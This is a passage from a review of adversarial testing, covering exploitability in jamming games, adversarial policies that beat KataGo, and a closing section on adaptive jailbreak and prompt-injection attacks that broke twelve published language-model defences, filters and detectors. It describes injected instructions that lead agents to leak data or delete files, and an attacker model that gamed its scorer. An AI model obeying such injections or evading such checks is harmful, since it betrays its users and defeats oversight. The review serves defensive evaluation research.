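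The very low figure of 0.0017 calls for caution. Its standard deviation is nearly four times the mean. Either most of the results were close to zero and a few were much higher, or some were negative, which would mean that the search for a best response had failed to find one. The second explanation is plausible because the study's settings give the exploitability calculation a learning rate and 20 iterations, which suggests a short gradient search. If so, all the figures in the table are lower bounds. PMAEC also calculates exploitability during training, just before it updates the part that weights the policies. If that update aims to reduce exploitability, PMAEC was trained on the measure used to compare the methods, and the others were not.

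In *Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-Jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar*, Li, Han and colleagues (2022) simulated a radar that tries to detect a target while a jammer on the target tries to hide it. The radar sends four pulses, each made of three shorter subpulses, and chooses one of three frequencies for each subpulse. For each pulse, the jammer can block one frequency, spread its power over the whole band, or listen to the first subpulse and jam whatever frequency it hears. Although the contest is small, it can unfold in about 332 million ways. The score is the probability that the radar detects the target.

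Li and colleagues trained both sides with deep counterfactual regret minimization (deep CFR), which uses neural networks to track regret at each decision. Exploitability fell faster with deep CFR than with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) or deep Q-learning, and deep Q-learning did not always converge. They plot these results but do not list the final values.

In another test, which is more informative about measurement, they fixed the radar's policy and trained a jammer against it with each of the three algorithms. Testers estimate exploitability this way. Lower numbers mean a more effective jammer.

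| Fixed radar policy | Deep CFR jammer | NFSP jammer | Deep Q-learning jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same frequency throughout each pulse | 0.783 | 0.871 | 0.867 |
| No frequency repeated within a pulse | 0.885 | 0.907 | 0.679 |

Deep CFR was the better attacker against the first radar, but deep Q-learning was better against the second. The lowest detection probability found for the second radar was 0.885 with deep CFR and 0.679 with deep Q-learning. A tester who used only deep CFR would have concluded that the second radar was safer than the first. Since every attacker gives a valid lower bound on exploitability, testers can run several and keep the most damaging result for each policy. By that measure the second radar is more vulnerable, although the study reports no repeated runs of this test and some of the differences may be due to chance.

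### Five large games with exact answers

Rudolph and colleagues avoided the problem of weak attackers by calculating exact best responses. They set out to test elaborate training methods, which they say are used in radar jamming, among other fields. Researchers had mostly compared such methods either by measuring exploitability in tiny games, where success means learning precise probabilities for a handful of situations, or by playing the trained policies against one another in large games. Head-to-head results are hard to interpret when policies can beat one another in a cycle.

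The five games have between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. Storing each full game tree would take too much memory, so the program uses a much more compact representation and computes payoffs as needed. An exact result takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware.

The 7,000 training runs came in two batches. For each of seven algorithms in each game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds. They then ran the five best combinations again with ten new seeds, to avoid favoring settings that had done well by luck. None of the more elaborate methods beat the ordinary policy-gradient ones, though NFSP came close in a few cases. PSRO mostly did badly, but in 3×3 Dark Hex several of its settings led to an exact equilibrium with some seeds and not with others, so a single training run could have given either result.

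Dark Hex also shows that a player can score poorly without being highly exploitable. Players try to connect opposite sides of a small board without seeing each other's moves, and whoever goes first can force a win. A player who goes second and loses every game therefore has an exploitability of zero.

In preliminary experiments, all of the algorithms were still improving at 10 million steps, the length of the main runs. Longer training could change the ranking, but the measurements don't depend on how hard anyone searched for an attack.

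### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go is far too large for exact calculation, but its programs offer the clearest example of how much ordinary testing can miss. Two players take turns to place stones on a 19×19 grid, capturing stones by surrounding them, and the winner is the one who controls more of the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the jamming experiments.)

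KataGo had learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search looks ahead through continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions that did no search, then faced stronger versions and more search as it started to win.

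The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after training that used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's own. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

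The researchers trained another attacker against the patched program, and it learned a much more serious attack. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Using 600 visits per move, the attacker won 97.3 percent of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting that can take over an hour per move. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo, or about 10 percent by a later estimate.

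If the players alternate colours, neither has an advantage, so the value of the game is a win rate of 50 percent. KataGo won 2.7 percent of its games at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability is at least 47 points out of a possible 50. People had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used either trick.

The attacker beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program, but loses easily to human amateurs. KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

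### Defended Go programs and new attackers

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions. It recovered to win 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still using a variation on the ring. Taken strictly as a bound, this result doesn't show that KataGo is exploitable, because an exact copy of KataGo would win 50 percent. The result is still alarming because the attacker loses to amateurs. To play nearly level with a superhuman program, it must have been using a specific weakness, and an attacker that used the same weakness and also played decently would presumably do better.

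*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was training on attack positions, which KataGo's developers had already been doing and had since expanded. The second trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

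| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
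| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All but one of these attackers used some form of the ring. The exception won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version. It tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no benefit, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recovering. The developers added examples of this attack and of a newer ring attack to the training in February 2024. The May 2024 version then lost 75 percent of its games at 4,096 visits to another ring attack that used a bigger, more oblong ring.

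The attackers' shares of computing power need careful reading because their totals include the training of the earlier attackers they started from. By Tseng and colleagues' figures, the attacker that beat the May 2024 version took 3,671 days of computing on one graphics processor, but 3,378 of those days went into training its predecessor. Adapting it to the new defence took only about 290 days, or 0.7 percent of the defender's total. The share for the transformer's attacker looks large because the transformer had trained for only 563 processor-days, while adapting the old attacker to it took about 410.

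The defenders' totals include KataGo's original Go training, which took 21,700 processor-days. The nine rounds of attack and defence added about 6,600. One of the new attackers took 1,401 processor-days, which is 5 percent of the combined total but about a fifth of the 6,600 added for the defence.

### Beating every stored attacker

In the nine-round contest, each defender with at least 16 visits usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Each attacker usually beat all the earlier defenders. Both sides would seem to be improving if judged by a test against stored opponents, like the one for telling improvement from circling.

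The final defender was still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker without exposing it to any of the intermediate defenders, starting from an early version that hadn't yet learned the ring attack. The new attacker still learned a form of the attack and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. Humans see only slight differences between the ring variants and can easily defend against them all. The defender seems to have learned each variant more or less separately, so beating the stored attackers showed only that it had learned to counter those particular versions.

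The same defender is an example of how a lower bound can mislead. At 4,096 visits, the new attacker's win rate levelled off at 4 percent. Someone who had trained only that attacker might have concluded that the defence worked as long as the program searched enough. But the final attacker from the nine-round contest won 59 percent of its games at the same setting.

The original, undefended KataGo did even better against the defender at 4,096 visits, winning 66 percent of games with the same amount of search, although it had not been trained to exploit the defender. The defender had become a weaker Go player, and exploitability counts losses to stronger play as well as losses to tricks. A tester who wants to know whether a defence has removed a particular weakness therefore needs to look at how the attacker wins as well as how often.

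Tseng and colleagues also suggest measuring what they call training-compute robustness, the least computing power needed to train an attacker that beats a program at a chosen rate. Testers can only put an upper limit on this, since somebody may later find an attack that needs less. By this measure the defences did have some effect. The nine-round defender was harder to beat at high search than the original KataGo, and quadrupling its search from 256 to 1,024 visits raised the computing power needed to train a successful attacker slightly more than fourfold. At low search, however, the new attacker learned to beat it sooner than the first ring attacker had learned to beat the undefended program.

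The transformer experiment tested a popular explanation for the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. A transformer trained only on its own games had the same weakness. Playing at 512 visits, it lost 2.5 percent of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions.

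Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result by alternating convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 recorded games from the original ring attacker, what they call the attack probability was 24 percent for the hybrid, compared with 70 percent for a purely convolutional network. The hybrid was also better at recognising rings and at ordinary play. But recorded games can't adapt to the new network, and KataGo's own defence had also stopped this attacker until the attacker trained further. An attacker trained against the hybrid would be a much harder test.

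Such tests take a lot of computing power, which makes them hard to run often. In the nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power by comparison. They suggest that a defender might eventually become robust if researchers could find new attacks quickly enough to train it on many more of them.

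## Training methods that aim to leave little to exploit

Training against one attacker after another left KataGo open to new attacks. Other methods aim for a policy that no attacker can exploit much. Such a policy usually gains less against a weak jammer than a policy built to exploit that jammer, so a radio designer has to decide how much safety to give up to do better against weak jammers.

### What a radio risks by exploiting a jammer

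Take the ten-channel radio that learned to dodge a sweeping jammer by moving to the channel the jammer had just left. Suppose it uses this dodge with probability q in each slot and otherwise hops uniformly over all ten channels. Its success rate is

0.9 + 0.1q against the sweeper
0.9 − 0.9q against a jammer that has learned the dodge

When q is one half, these are 95 and 45 percent. For each point the radio gains against the sweeper, it risks losing nine against a jammer that has learned the dodge, so the dodge helps on average only if the chance of facing such a jammer is below one in ten.

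The radio gets a much better trade-off by hopping at random among the nine channels that the sweeper is not about to block. If it does this with probability q, it still scores 0.9 + 0.1q against the sweeper, but its worst-case score is 0.9 − q/90. The possible gain is now nine times the possible loss, so the policy raises the expected score unless the probability that the jammer has learned it is above 0.9.

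Game theorists look for policies like this one by setting a safety budget, ε. A policy is ε-safe if its worst case is no more than ε below the value of the game, and the player picks the ε-safe policy that does best against the opponent it expects. In the ten-channel game, the worst-case chance of being hit is the largest probability the radio gives to any channel. Setting ε to 1/90, about 1.1 percentage points, caps that probability at 1/9, and the best policy is then to hop evenly among the nine safe channels. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a similar worst-case limit to every policy a learner uses, including those it tries only to gather information.

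A restricted Nash response, which *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes, leads to the same policies. The player assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with probability p and otherwise plays a best response to the player. For the ten-channel radio, uniform hopping remains optimal as long as p is below one in ten. Above that, the radio should drop the channel the sweeper is predicted to block and hop uniformly over the other nine.

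*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) recounts Ganzfried and Sandholm's method for exploiting an opponent without ever expecting to fall below the value of the game. The player risks only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away, which they call gifts. Gifts may be scarce in jamming. A radio that hops uniformly loses a tenth of its messages whichever channel the jammer blocks, so a jammer that sweeps the channels is predictable but gives nothing away. A jammer that has to stop transmitting to listen does give gifts. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines regret minimization with minimax play to exploit weak opponents in repeated games with "essentially no expected risk". Without gifts, exploiting the jammer carries some risk, because any departure from uniform hopping makes the radio's worst case worse.

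An opponent can also create the pattern on purpose. *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) credits Sandholm with naming this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem. If a jammer sweeps for 90 slots, a radio that always dodges gets nine more messages through than it would by hopping uniformly. If the jammer then blocks the channel the radio dodges to, it cancels that gain in ten slots. It would need 810 slots to cancel the same gain against the radio that hops among the nine safe channels.

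### Minimax Q-learning

Minimax Q-learning makes no attempt to exploit anyone. For each state s, it stores a value Q(s, a, o) for every pair of a radio action a and a jammer action o. After a slot with reward r and next state s′, it updates

Q(s, a, o) ← Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a, o) ]

V(s) ← max over π of the minimum over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

where π is a set of probabilities over the radio's actions and the sum runs over those actions. V(s) is the best score the radio can guarantee from state s, and the probabilities that achieve it become its policy there. A small linear program finds both.

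Because the table stores a separate value for each jammer action, the method can find a safe policy without training against a dangerous opponent. If the ten-channel radio treats every slot as the same state, a sweeping jammer eventually exposes it to every combination of its own channel and the jammer's, and it learns to hop uniformly. But if the state includes the channel the jammer just blocked, the sweeping jammer takes only one action in each state. The entries for the other actions keep their initial values, so the policy depends partly on those values.

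The jamming evidence for the method is limited. *A Survey on Applications of Model-Free Strategy Learning in Cognitive Wireless Networks* (2015) describes simulations in which minimax-Q did better than a myopic radio, which ignored future payoffs, and a radio that picked channels uniformly whatever the attacker did. Uniform choice is optimal when channels are equal and slots are independent, so the gain over it must have come from differences between channels or from planning ahead. Neither comparison measures how well a jammer could do if it were trained against the finished policy. Littman ran that kind of test in his soccer game.

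The method also requires knowing what the jammer did in every slot. An acknowledgement shows that the radio's own channel was clear, but not which of the other nine the jammer blocked. Zhang and colleagues call this requirement generally impractical. Computation is a smaller obstacle in a game of that size. With ten channels and a jammer that can choose among eight blocks, the table has 80 entries per state, compared with ten in ordinary Q-learning.

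### Fictitious play with neural networks

In fictitious play, only the average policy approaches equilibrium, so the player needs a way to play that average. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) gives each player two networks. One uses deep Q-learning to find a best response to the opponent's current behavior. The other learns to imitate the average of the best-response network's past choices, which are stored in a memory. During training, each player mostly follows its average network and sometimes its best-response network, so the opponent trains mainly against the average. The average network is the final policy.

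Neither network needs a record of the opponent's actions, so a player using NFSP needs to observe less than one using minimax-Q. But the designer needs a simulator in which a jammer can train alongside the radio, and the safety of the result is limited by how realistic that jammer's abilities are.

*Enhanced Radar Anti-Jamming With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies NFSP to a radar and a jammer that each have only partial information. It organizes the radar's many possible actions into a hierarchy to make learning easier, and reports more accurate decisions and faster convergence than other recent methods. However, a radar can converge quickly to a policy that a new jammer would beat.

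Li and colleagues trained radars against two restricted jammers in their simulated contest. Against one that used only two of the three frequencies, the NFSP radar detected the target with a probability of 0.934, and a radar trained by deep Q-learning reached 0.956. Against a jammer that could only listen to the start of each pulse and jam the frequency it heard, NFSP reached about 0.96 and deep Q-learning 0.887. So NFSP's caution didn't consistently lower its detection rate against weak opponents. However, these jammers couldn't learn, and one training run per result (the study mentions no repeats) is weak evidence for ranking the algorithms.

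### Growing a population of best responses

The double oracle method keeps a short list of policies for each side instead of a running average. It repeats three steps:

1. Solve the small game in which each side may use only the policies on its list.
2. Find each side's best response, among all possible policies, to the other side's solution.
3. Add those best responses to the lists, and stop when neither side has anything better to add.

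The method works well on the contest between a ten-channel radio and a jammer that blocks three neighbouring channels. In this example, the radio starts with only channel 1 and the jammer with only the block that covers it. The table shows both sides' lists each time the jammer has finished responding to the radio's latest addition.

| Radio's channels | Jammer's blocks | Radio's guaranteed success | Channel the radio adds next |
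|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | 0% | 10 |
| 1, 10 | 1–3, 8–10 | 50% | 4 |
| 1, 4, 10 | 1–3, 4–6, 8–10 | 67% | 7 |
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | 1–3, 4–6, 7–9, 8–10 | 75% | none |

The method reaches the value of the game, 75 percent, after trying four of the ten channels and four of the jammer's eight blocks. Ties happened to break favorably. When the radio added channel 4, channels 5, 6 and 7 looked equally good, and choosing 5 could have made the lists longer.

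Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend this to games too large for exact answers. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response, and simulated matches estimate how each policy scores against the others. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO that solves each small game for its equilibrium converges in finite games if the learner has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. But the lists may have to grow until they include every policy, and in some games double oracle provably needs exponentially many rounds. Training can also overfit to the equilibrium of the small game, which may give no weight to policies that would be useful for training the next best response. A common remedy is to keep a minimum probability on every stored policy.

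Bighashdel and colleagues cite a good way to interpret a search that finds no improvement: "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (a Nash equilibrium).

Both halves of the loop take a lot of computation. Each best response is a complete reinforcement learning problem, and each new policy has to play every stored opponent. If both lists hold k policies, adding one to each requires estimates for 2k + 1 new pairings. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, avoid these matches by letting the mixture of stored opponents adapt while the new policy trains against it. On two small poker games, this ran 50 times faster and needed a tenth of the data for similar exploitability. They also prove that their procedure steadily reduces exploitability, which earlier versions of PSRO did not guarantee.

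An earlier online version of double oracle resets the mixture to equal weights whenever it adds a policy. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been available from the start. This takes one calculation, because the policy's total score against all past opponents equals its score against their average, multiplied by the number of rounds. If the existing policies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new one gets 3, the mixture becomes 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each policy 1/3.

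With k policies and T rounds, the bound on exploitability improves from roughly √(k ln k / T) to √(k/T), as long as the penalty for adding policies grows no faster than k. The proof bounds regret, because in a zero-sum game the exploitability of the two average policies, summed over both sides, is at most the sum of the players' average regrets. But the improved bound covers only the policies already on the lists, and a new attacker might use one that the search never found.

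A 2022 simulation of a jammed satellite link used double oracle to divide power among several channels. A channel works if its signal is strong enough relative to the interference, so the contest is a version of Colonel Blotto. When the two sides had equal budgets, allowing for the extra power a transmitter needs to overcome interference, both tended to spread their power over all the channels. As the jammer's budget grew, the transmitter concentrated on one or two channels while the jammer covered them all. The transmitter still has to randomize, because if it always divided its power equally among three channels, a jammer with an equal budget could put half its power on each of two channels and block both.

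The satellite researchers computed best responses by mathematical programming and stopped when neither side could gain more than a small amount. This rule tests the finished mixture of strategies against a new, nearly ideal jammer, which is more than most jamming studies do. The test holds only within their model, where each side knows the other's budget. For repeated contests, they tested a regret-based learner against a jammer that drew its allocations from a fixed distribution.

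PSRO has done less well elsewhere, as the exploitability figures for the electromagnetic arena and for the large games of Rudolph and colleagues showed. The policy-gradient methods that matched or beat PSRO in those games also don't have to solve a new learning problem every round.

### Predicting the jammer

*Know Thy Enemy* (2022) starts from the complaint that equilibrium play is overcautious when the jammer is not very good. Its radio uses a deep version of minimax-Q to estimate the value of every pair of actions. It also trains an imitation of the jammer on the jammer's past choices. Instead of guarding against the worst jammer action, the radio weights each one by its predicted probability and picks the channel a that maximizes

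Σ μ(o | s) Q(s, a, o)

where μ(o | s) is the predicted probability that the jammer takes action o in state s.

In simulation, the radio's success rate was 30 percent higher with this method than with equilibrium play or with reinforcement learning that doesn't treat the jammer as a separate player. In the later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the method beat equilibrium play by only about 10 percent, so the size of its advantage seems to depend a good deal on the setting.

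Like minimax-Q, the method has to observe the jammer's actions. It also loses the guarantee, because always picking the highest-scoring channel makes the radio predictable to a jammer that can reproduce its prediction. In the ten-channel game, such a jammer could block every message. Wang and colleagues' imitation defence reduced this risk by choosing at random whenever the imitation predicted a hit.

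For games small enough to solve, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) proposes calculating the exact worst case of each counter-strategy in the original game before the player uses it. The player then decides how much of that risk to accept based on the evidence it has collected about the opponent. A radio choosing among equal channels could make the same check with very little computation, by looking at the probability of its most likely channel. Chen and Zhou's limit on how predictable their radio may become serves much the same purpose.

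### A radar that learns the jammer's rule

Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, frame the problem in terms of regret. Their simulated radar sends pulses of four subpulses, each on one of three frequencies, giving 81 possible combinations. Each pulse receives a penalty between 0 and 1, which falls as the signal becomes clearer relative to the interference.

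They compare ways of estimating costs for what is essentially multiplicative weights. The standard method, Exp3, learns only the cost of the combination it used. Their action-modelling method identifies which frequencies the jammer used and works out what all 81 combinations would have cost. Over N pulses, its regret against the best single combination, which they call static regret, is at most

2 √((σ² + 1) N ln 81)

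where σ² is the variance of the radar's cost estimates. If σ² is negligible, the bound after 10,000 pulses is about 419, or 0.042 per pulse. The corresponding bound for Exp3 also grows with the square root of the number of combinations, which is a factor of nine here.

Their opponent-modelling method makes a stronger assumption, that the jammer follows a fixed rule based on the last few pulses. It counts how often each recent history led to each jammer action, and keeps a separate radar policy for every history. This allows a bound on universal regret, which compares the radar with the best choice for each individual pulse:

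2 √((σ² + 1) N |H| ln 81)

where |H| is the number of possible histories. That number can be enormous. If the history includes two pulses from both sides, and the jammer also has 81 combinations, there are about 43 million histories. The bound then promises nothing until the radar has sent about 760 million pulses, which takes nearly nine days at the simulated rate of 1,000 per second. The changing jammers in the experiments look only at the radar's own last two pulses. This reduces the number of histories to 6,561 and the wait to about two minutes.

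In practice the method learned faster than its bound suggests. The table shows roughly how many pulses each learner needed to keep its signal at 3 decibels above the interference and noise, averaged over 1,000 trials.

| Jammer | Opponent modelling | Action modelling | Exp3 | Deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary: fixed probabilities | 8 | 1,500 | 9,000 | 40,000 |
| Non-stationary: fixed rule without randomness | 1,200 | Not reached | Not reached | 200,000 |
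| Non-stationary: fixed rule with randomness | 2,200 | Not reached | Not reached | 1.2 million |

Against the randomized rule, that is a little over two seconds of pulses for opponent modelling and 20 minutes for deep Q-learning.

The jammers were easy to beat once the radar had learned how they behaved. The stationary jammer never used the third frequency, so the radar could stay there. The randomized jammer picked one of the two most common frequencies in the radar's last two pulses, so a radar that used one frequency for each whole pulse and rotated through all three would avoid it every time. But a jammer that learned the rotation could hit every subpulse. Choosing each frequency at random would keep two-thirds of the subpulses clear, on average, against any jammer that had to guess.

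None of the test jammers learns, and the universal bound depends on the jammer not learning. Its proof treats each history as a small problem in which the jammer's behavior never changes. A learning jammer may respond differently the next time the same history comes up. The radar's counts would then mix old behavior with new. After seeing a history 1,000 times under one rule, the radar would have to see it another 1,000 times under a new rule before the two carried equal weight. A jammer could use this delay to teach the radar a habit and then exploit that habit. Discarding old counts would shorten the delay but would not restore the guarantee.

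The static bound still holds against a jammer that learns, because it doesn't depend on how the jammer chooses its actions. After 10,000 pulses, the action-modelling radar's average cost would be at most about 0.042 above the value of the game, even if the jammer had been learning throughout. Action modelling is therefore the safer method against a learner, although it did worse than opponent modelling in all three tests. Both methods require the radar to identify the jammer's frequency in every subpulse, even when the radar isn't using that frequency.

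### Training against many opponents at once

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested their defence against new learners, as Littman did. An earlier defence had trained a player against one adversary. The player learned to resist it, but repeating the attack produced another adversary that beat the player. Czempin and Gleave suspected that the player had seen too few kinds of opponent.

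Czempin and Gleave train a main player against a population of n opponents that differ only in their random starting weights. They alternate between updating the opponents and updating the main player, keeping the other side fixed each time. Every player gets 25 million steps of experience. They then freeze the main player and train new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps. In most settings, they train five main players and attack each with three adversaries.

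In a zero-sum version of laser tag, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outscore a player trained by ordinary self-play, and almost twice as many to outscore one trained with 80 opponents. But training that second player and its opponents took 81 times as much experience as training the player alone.

The gain was also temporary, because adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained players on average. Against the self-play players, adversaries' average scores fell after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training became unstable, in which case the scores fell more because of problems with the attackers' training than because the self-play players were strong. Population training delayed successful attacks but didn't clearly reduce how much a persistent attacker could win.

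Results were better in a game called Simple Push, in which one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to infer it. The researchers added a channel of 50 meaningless signals because they found no successful attack without it. With a population of only two, the attacked player scored close to what a self-play player scored against its normal training partner. Adversaries did better only if they trained for at least as many steps as the player had. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 were not clearly better than two. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the population size needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and that limiting how often an attacker can play against the finished policy gives further protection.

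When a jammer and a radio try to guess each other's channel, keeping earlier jammers may matter more than training many at once. Suppose each phase of training runs to completion and the radio has settled on channel A. All 80 jammers then learn to block A, whatever their starting weights, because that is the only best response. When the radio moves to B, all 80 follow. Double oracle would keep a jammer on A after adding one on B, so the radio would have to train against both.

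## Language-model defences under static and adaptive attack

Littman tested a finished soccer-playing program by training a new opponent against it, and other researchers beat the Go program KataGo in the same way. Defences of large language models are now tested similarly, against two main kinds of attack.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with building a weapon. The attacker is the model's user. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for somebody else. If the model follows them, it may send the user's private data to the attacker or delete the user's files.

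A static attack is fixed before the attacker knows anything about the defence, and often comes from a published list. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned to beat the particular defence under test. Researchers usually report an attack success rate for both. Some calculate it as the share of attempts that work, and others as the share of tasks on which at least one attempt works, which can be much higher.

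### The lesson from image classifiers

Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers proposed many defences, but others soon broke them with variants of simple, familiar attacks. An attacker normally calculates which small changes would most increase the classifier's error. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke defences that made this calculation unreliable. Those defences stopped the standard attacks but didn't remove the errors, and attacks adapted to the defences found them again. In 2020, Tramèr and three colleagues broke another set of defences with adapted attacks.

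Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers overlooked this lesson when they turned to language models. Most tests of a new defence use either a fixed list of known attack prompts or an automated attack that uses little computing power and takes no account of the defence. They consider this testing worse than that in image research a decade earlier.

Part of the difficulty is that attacks on text are harder to automate than attacks on images. Algorithms that need little computation break image defences more reliably than any person could, but skilled people are still often better than automated attacks at breaking the defences of language models.

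### Twelve defences and four ways to attack them

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences. Each attack repeated four steps: propose candidate prompts, score how close each came to working, select the promising ones, and update the method for producing the next batch.

The researchers used four families of attack: gradient, reinforcement learning, search and human. Gradient attacks calculate which changes to the text would make the unwanted output more likely. The researchers consider these unreliable on text and used them against only one defence. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes prompts, and training adjusts its weights according to how the prompts score. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts and another model grades the results from 1 to 10,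 with up to 800 queries to the target. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The researchers checked the successes by hand because an attacker can also learn to fool the scoring system. In one test, the reinforcement learning attacker raised its score just by repeating a string many times.

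Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The researchers tested both on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar. Each cell of the table gives the success rate of one fixed attack template, then that of the adaptive search.

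| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise these results as success rates as low as 1 percent for static attacks and more than 95 percent for adaptive search. The contrast is real, but the 1 percent comes from MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini and Llama, the fixed template still worked in 21 to 28 percent of scenarios, so the two defences did little even against a static attack.

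GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of how static tests can mislead. With no added defence, it resisted the fixed template every time, but the search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios. It is also the main exception to the headline result, because spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75 to 47 percent. Nasr and colleagues still conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. They expect a larger attack budget, such as several searches in parallel, to break GPT-5 Mini too. Results vary a lot between single searches, so part of the 28-point difference may be chance.

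### Defences trained on known attacks

MetaSecAlign is the most direct test of overfitting in the study because it is a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on templated injections. The fine-tuning reduced the fixed template's success rate from 35 to 5 percent, but the search's success rate only from 100 to 96 percent. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries it needed rose from 14 to 37.

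The main problem seems to have been the change of attack, because the model resisted the fixed template well when it had the same tools. It had trained without tools, so the unfamiliar setting might also explain some of the failure.

Two other defences trained on known attacks did no better. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed on every test prompt under the reinforcement learning attack. StruQ, which targets prompt injection, failed in every case the researchers tried. Most of the successful attacks on these trained defences imitated system-level instructions.

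The same thing had happened with image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection against new ones. Training helped when each stage used new attacks made against the current version of the classifier, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

A defence designed to resist an adaptive attacker can still fail against a stronger one. Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a test prompt and treats the input as malicious if the model fails to repeat the key. Its designers trained it with a minimax objective and reported that it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement learning attacker scored poorly at first, but partway through training it found a few prompts that partly worked. Its score then rose sharply, and it eventually got past the defence in every case. A tester who had stopped before the rise would have concluded that the defence was sound.

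### Filters, secrets and human attackers

Four of the 12 defences are filters, separate programs that flag suspicious text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, the search succeeded in 90 to 94 percent of scenarios against three of them and in 71 percent against the fourth, PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74 to 39 percent.

MELON relies on a secret dummy request. It runs the model a second time with this in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model repeats any tool call from the first run. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without being told about this defence, and a full description raised this to 95 percent.

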